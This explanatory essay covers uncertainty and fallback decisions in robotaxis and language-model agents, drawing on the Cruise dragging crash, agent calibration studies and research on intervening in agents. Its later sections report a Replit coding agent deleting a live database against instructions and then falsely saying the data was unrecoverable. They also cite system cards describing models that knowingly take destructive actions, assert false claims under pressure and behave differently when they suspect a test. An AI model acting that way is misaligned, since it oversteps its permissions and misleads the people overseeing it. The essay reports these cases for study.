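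Waymo paused its service during the power cut and afterwards gave its cars more information about regional outages. At a city hearing in March 2026, Jain said that the company could now send instructions to the whole fleet, so that cars at traffic lights that had lost power "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). This is a sensible remedy when many cars meet the same unfamiliar situation at once, because one person can establish that the city has lost power and tell every car, instead of answering the same question hundreds of times. Each car still has to determine whether its own junction is clear.

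The remedy works only for novelties that someone has recognised, and other kinds have since stranded Waymo's cars. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 News, 2026) describes dozens of robotaxis stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, some of which ran out of power and needed towing. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026, after several cars failed to get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams.

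### Pulling over with a person underneath

A car that stops in a traffic lane can cause harm, so designers often have it pull over instead. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. Koopman (2024) reconstructs what happened next in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, using reports that Cruise commissioned.

| Seconds after impact | Event |
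|---|---|
| −0.8 | The pedestrian enters the car's lane. Braking now would avoid hitting her, but the car speeds up slightly. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. Its software classifies the collision as a side impact. |
| 1.8 | The car stops with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it starts to pull over. |
| Less than 5 | Remote staff connect and can see and hear the collision, but the car is already moving. |
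| 5.8 | Wheel slip makes the car slow down. |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet. |

The car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. The software detected from the wheel slip that something was wrong with the car's motion, but it never detected that a person was trapped.

A fallback offers little protection if choosing it depends on the same perception that has just failed. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying put according to the type and severity of the collision. It chose the wrong response because it had misread the collision. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering firm Exponent found that the car had misidentified the woman's location, its own location and which part of it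 had hit her.

Engineers call the state the car was trying to reach a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily one that makes the risk as low as possible. Stopping at the kerb may be safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but the car has to drive there first.

Waiting a few seconds would have been worthwhile here. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, and the car had braked because the unidentified object in front of it could have been a person. If a short wait had a loss of 0.5 and dragging someone had a loss of 100, a chance of about 0.5% that someone was underneath would have justified waiting. Koopman recommends such a wait after any collision a car detects. He suspects Cruise's designers wanted the cars to clear the road quickly because of public criticism of earlier robotaxis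 that blocked traffic. The penalty for needless braking in Uber's test car involved a similar trade-off.

Operators who can see the scene may still report it incorrectly. The remote staff had seen the pedestrian on the car's hood, but the company first classed the crash as a "minor collision" based on their description. Senior managers didn't receive a clear account of the dragging until the next morning.

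California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company recalled the software in 950 cars. Cruise said the new version would have kept the car where it was. The company estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023). At that rate, even a large test programme might never encounter one.

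The update corrected the response to one kind of collision. Staying put would be wrong for a car that had stopped on a railway crossing or next to a fire. Designers can make a short wait the default after a collision, but the car still needs a way to detect when waiting is more dangerous than moving.

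## Language-model agents and long sequences of actions

A language-model agent that books travel or edits code may take dozens of actions in one task, whereas a robotaxi that has just hit something has to make one choice quickly. Researchers call the agent's whole sequence of actions and observations a *trajectory*. Confidence estimates can be accurate for each action and still be badly wrong for the trajectory.

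### Two steps and one coin

Suppose a task has two steps, each of which succeeds half the time, and the agent states a confidence of 50% at each step. These estimates are perfectly calibrated, and multiplying them gives a 25% chance of completing the task. Lin and colleagues show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that this product can be too low or too high. The task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed whenever the same hidden coin lands heads, but it never succeeds if the first step needs heads and the second needs tails.

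For two steps with success probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> and a correlation of ρ between them,

$$\Pr(\text{both succeed}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With both probabilities at one half, this is ¼ + ρ/4, which gives 50%, 25% and 0% for correlations of 1, 0 and −1.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to fail. Suppose each of 50 steps fails 1% of the time. If the failures all occur in the same trajectories, only 1% of trajectories contain one. If failures are independent, about 40% do, and if no trajectory has more than one, 50% do. The uncertainty estimates for individual steps are equally well calibrated in all three cases.

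The correct product uses conditional probabilities. Write *q<sub>t</sub>* for the chance that step *t* succeeds given that every earlier step did. Then the chance that all *T* steps succeed is

$$R = \prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t$$

In the coin example, *q*<sub>2</sub> is 100% in the first case and 0% in the second. The later factors are hard to estimate because few trajectories get that far without an error.

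In the household simulator ALFWorld, errors tended to cluster. Lin and colleagues counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen an expert planner's route to the goal. For one model, multiplying the steps' success rates predicted that 49% of trajectories would be error-free after 20 steps, but 62% were. After 50 steps, the predicted share was 14% and the actual share was 27%.

When errors cluster, the product of an agent's per-step confidences underestimates its chance of completing the whole sequence. Overconfidence has the opposite effect. If an agent states 95% confidence at each of four independent steps but succeeds at only 80% of them, the product is 81%, while its actual chance of completing all four is 41%. In chains of four unrelated questions, average calibration errors of 16 to 20 percentage points per question grew to between 36 and 53 points for the whole chain.

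### When a failed step can be repaired

These products equal the chance of completing the task only if a single failed step ruins the task. Agents often retry a failed search or correct a bad edit, so the chance of success also depends on how often they recover. Lin and colleagues review one approach that treats the agent as moving between a few states, such as "on track" and "astray", until it succeeds or fails for good.

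Suppose an agent that is on track has a 10% chance of finishing at each step and a 5% chance of going astray. If going astray is final, it completes two tasks in three. If it gets back on track half the time, its chance of success *r* satisfies

$$r = \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\,r$$

so *r* is 80%. The agent goes astray equally often in both cases, and a perfect forecast of each misstep would not reveal the difference.

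A researcher can also define a successful step as one after which the task can still be completed. A wrong search then counts as a success if the agent can redo it, and a step that looks correct counts as a failure if it makes the task impossible to complete. Under this definition, the task succeeds exactly when every step does. But the agent was trying to estimate whether the task can still be completed, and nobody can observe that during the task.

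### What agents add to chance and ignorance

Tools bring in errors from outside the model. A search may return contradictory results, or a database may return an outdated price. The agent can often reduce this uncertainty by repeating the query or consulting another source, much as a second look can help identify an object on the road.

An agent can also treat an early mistake as fact in later steps. Suppose it misreads 12 June as 21 June in its first step. Every later flight search uses the wrong date but runs normally, so the agent has good reason to be confident in each one. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026) call this a "spiral of hallucination", in which the agent's error becomes part of the context for its next decision.

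When several agents work together, one may accept another's confident claim without learning how uncertain the other agent was. Their agreement may also be weak evidence that they are right if they had the same training. Three checkers that each miss 10% of errors will all miss the same error once in a thousand cases if their misses are independent, but once in ten if they always miss the same errors.

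Repeating a task several times and comparing the results could expose some of these problems, but a second run may send another email or delete another file. Even sampling ten candidate actions at each of 50 steps takes 500 generations. Developers therefore tend to use signals that take less computation, such as the confidence that an agent states in words.

### Checking confidence along the way

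Lin and colleagues propose a measure that covers the whole trajectory, the *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error*. At chosen checkpoints, the agent states the probability that it will complete the task. The measure is the usual ECE of these forecasts, pooled over all checkpoints. It requires only the final outcome of each task, so nobody has to judge the individual steps.

Pooling the checkpoints can hide errors, because an agent that is underconfident early and equally overconfident late may get a score near zero. Lin and colleagues therefore also report a signed gap for each step, which is the average forecast minus the success rate among trajectories that reach that step.

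The experiments tested two models on 300 questions that required combining several documents, with at most six steps per question, and two models on ALFWorld, with at most 50 steps per task. They compared the models' stated confidence with a baseline that predicts success from the step number alone. Positive gaps in the table mean overconfidence.

| | Tasks completed | Early gap (points) | Late gap (points) | Better at ranking successes above failures |
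|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, questions | 66% | −9.6 | +28.6 | Stated confidence (AUROC 0.59 against 0.56) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions | 72% | +24.5 | +60.8 | Stated confidence (the baseline was at chance) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, household | 51% | −11.7 | +42.0 | Step number (0.76 against 0.53) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, household | 32% | +30.1 | +83.2 | Step number (0.77 against 0.29) |

All four models were overconfident late in the task, although Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 checkpoints. The drift arises partly because the set of trajectories still running changes over time. In the household environment, successful agents usually finished early, so most of those still working near step 50 were going to fail, and they did not lower their forecasts enough. The early finishes also explain why the step number predicted success so well there.

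The usefulness of stated confidence for ranking varied by model. Gemini's and Qwen2.5's confidence both outperformed the step number, but only Gemini's advantage remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Llama's confidence was misleading, because its forecasts tended to be higher in trajectories that failed.

For Qwen2.5, the pooled calibration error was 12.5 points, while the signed gap rose from −17 points at the first step to +32 at the sixth. Recalibration reduced the pooled error to 2.8 points but left the late gaps almost unchanged, so a developer who looked only at the pooled figure would have wrongly concluded that the problem was solved.

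The household agents also stated their confidence in each action. On average, that confidence was too low throughout the task, even late on, when their forecasts for the whole task were far too high. A developer who has checked one kind of confidence therefore can't assume the other is wrong in the same direction.

The first mistake usually came early, about a third of the way through the trajectory for Qwen3.5 and a fifth for Llama. The agents' confidence in the action at that step averaged about 85%. In roughly 60% of these trajectories, the agent later got back to where it had been before the mistake, as measured by the planner's remaining route. Yet at most one in ten succeeded. Lin and colleagues attribute the failures to the steps used to undo the damage. Lost time may not be the whole explanation, because harder tasks probably produce both more mistakes and more failures. Even so,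 a warning that comes late in the task is clearly of limited use.

### The gain from stepping in

Even a perfect forecast of failure doesn't determine what an agent should do. Suppose an agent buying a plane ticket has an 80% chance of having the wrong date. Buying the wrong ticket has a loss of 10, and handing the task to a person, who would notice the error, has a loss of 1.

| | Continue | Hand over | Gain from handing over |
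|---|---|---|---|
| Before the purchase | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| After buying a non-refundable ticket | 8 | 9 | −1 |

Both rows have the same chance of failure, but the person can prevent it only in the first. Handing over before the purchase would be worthwhile even if the chance of a wrong date were only 15%.

Researchers call this gain the *intervention advantage*. If *h* is everything that has happened so far and *L* is the expected loss, the advantage of an intervention *i* is

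$$A_i(h) = L(\text{continue} \mid h) - L(i \mid h)$$

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed household tasks in ALFWorld up to a chosen point, then compared what happened when the agent continued, handed over to an expert or quit. At points where the predicted chance of failure was above 70%, handing over was best 46% of the time and quitting 48%. Recalibrating a confidence score cut its calibration error from 46.3 points to 0.6, but this did not help to separate the two or improve the decisions, because it left the order of the cases unchanged.

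The monitor did better when it learned to predict the value of handing over instead of the chance of failure. Its average shortfall from the best available action fell from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where completing a task is worth 1 before deductions for steps and handovers. In a live test on 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when called, a monitor trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35% of the tasks, and 45% succeeded. A monitor that reacted to predicted failure handed over 48%, and 37% succeeded.

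The gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems, where intervening only meant having the same model check its answer. The training also requires an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is possible in a simulated kitchen but usually not in a customer's inbox.

Interrupting an agent can also ruin a task that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a critic that predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, it either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On multi-document questions, this lowered the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to below 40%, while GLM-4.7 lost 0 to 4 percentage points.

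They explain the results with three rates. The agent fails a share *p* of tasks without help, the intervention rescues a share *r* of those failures, and it disrupts a share *d* of the tasks that would have succeeded. The change in the success rate is

$$\Delta = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

so stepping in helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a pilot on ALFWorld, one agent failed 89% of the time, with a rescue rate of 12% and a disruption rate of 56%. The threshold was therefore 82%, and the formula predicted a gain of almost five points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the warnings raised success from 5.8% to 8.6%. If the same rates applied to an agent that failed 40% of the time, stepping in would reduce its success by 29 points.

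Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 tasks before using such a critic. A pilot of that size can reveal serious harm, but its estimate of the disruption rate will be imprecise for a weak agent, because at a success rate of 11% only five or six of the 50 tasks would have succeeded without help. Their interventions were also crude. A retry by the same agent rescues fewer tasks than a handover to a stronger one, which may explain much of the difference from the results of Zhang, Wan and colleagues.

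### Using doubt during the task

In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang, Choubey and colleagues describe a method for acting on an agent's stated confidence without extra training. At each step, the agent proposes an action, rates its confidence from 0 to 1 and explains its doubts. The agent keeps the rating and explanation in its memory so it can consider them in later steps.

If the confidence is below a threshold, typically between 0.8 and 1, the agent reconsiders before acting. It generates three new proposals that must address the doubts it listed, and scores each distinct action *a* by

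$$S(a) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} c_k\,[a_k = a]$$

where *c<sub>k</sub>* is the confidence in proposal *k* and the bracket is 1 if that proposal amounts to action *a* and 0 otherwise. If two proposals are to open a drawer, with confidences of 0.7 and 0.8, and one is to check the fridge, with a confidence of 0.95, the drawer wins by 0.50 to 0.32. If the best score is still too low, the agent loads its full history and tries again.

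| | Household tasks completed | Online shopping tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Agreement among several samples | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Doubts kept in memory | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reconsidering when confidence is low | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Most of the improvement came from reconsidering. Sampling several answers without any stated doubts achieved more than half of the improvement, but the full method still beat sampling by five to six points.

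Zhang, Choubey and colleagues report that in the household the method corrected 14.3% of the standard agent's failures and spoiled 3.6% of its successes. These figures are presumably shares of all tasks, because the difference between them equals the overall gain of 10.7 points. If so, the method corrected 39% of failures and spoiled 6% of successes. By the formula of Vasudev and colleagues, it would then help any agent that fails more than about 13% of the time, provided these two rates were similar. The critic that Vasudev and colleagues used had to meet a much harder condition.

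Reconsidering also raised the agent's confidence, often by more in tasks that failed than in tasks that succeeded. Agents tended to start successful tasks with high confidence, which left less room for an increase. But some agents also became more confident in a bad plan as they reconsidered it, and a monitor that used only the revised confidence would have missed the warning in their lower initial confidence.

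### The deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. Lemkin said publicly that the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, which turned out to be false. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said that the company would separate development databases from live ones.

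Most uncertainty estimates would probably not have flagged this command. Database commands are routine for a coding agent and usually run as written, so high confidence in the step could have been justified, and a novelty detector would have found little unusual. A high predicted chance of failure for the whole project would not have singled out this command.

The agent should compare the expected loss from running the command with the loss from asking first. If asking has a loss of 1 and deleting data that someone needs has a loss of 10,000, the agent should ask whenever the chance that someone needs the data is above 0.01%. None of the stated confidences in these experiments is nearly that accurate, so the agent should ask every time.

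A developer can enforce this by withholding permission for whole classes of irreversible operations, which Lin and colleagues call *capability gating*. This limits the worst harm even if the agent's confidence is unreliable. Somebody still has to decide which operations to block, and an agent may find another command that does the same damage. Lemkin had given the agent a suitable rule, but only as an instruction, which the agent was able to ignore.

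### What developers report about current models

An agent may also take a destructive action without being uncertain about it. In the June 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that the model sometimes takes "reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals". Anthropic's study of the model's internal workings indicates that it is aware these actions are transgressive when it takes them. A monitor that looks for uncertainty could easily miss such an action.

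Newer models appear to be more careful. OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in tests in realistic browsing and office environments, the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. The comparison shows progress, but a company deciding whether to give an agent access to a live database needs to know how often the agent takes such actions.

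Anthropic reports that some unwanted actions by Claude Mythos 5.1 occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. It says these actions were aimed at completing the user's task. A completion is a single response, so if a task takes 50 responses, up to one task in 200 could include such an action.

These figures measure behaviour, not overconfidence. Outside experiments, such as the one with Gemini 3.1 Pro, are more informative about overconfidence. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its recent predecessors and more often follows instructions to assert claims it can identify as false. This is a problem for any method that relies on stated confidence, because a model may sound certain when an operator tells it to, even without grounds for certainty.

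Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. If the model is more careful when it suspects a test, its rate of destructive actions on real databases will be higher than the measured rate.
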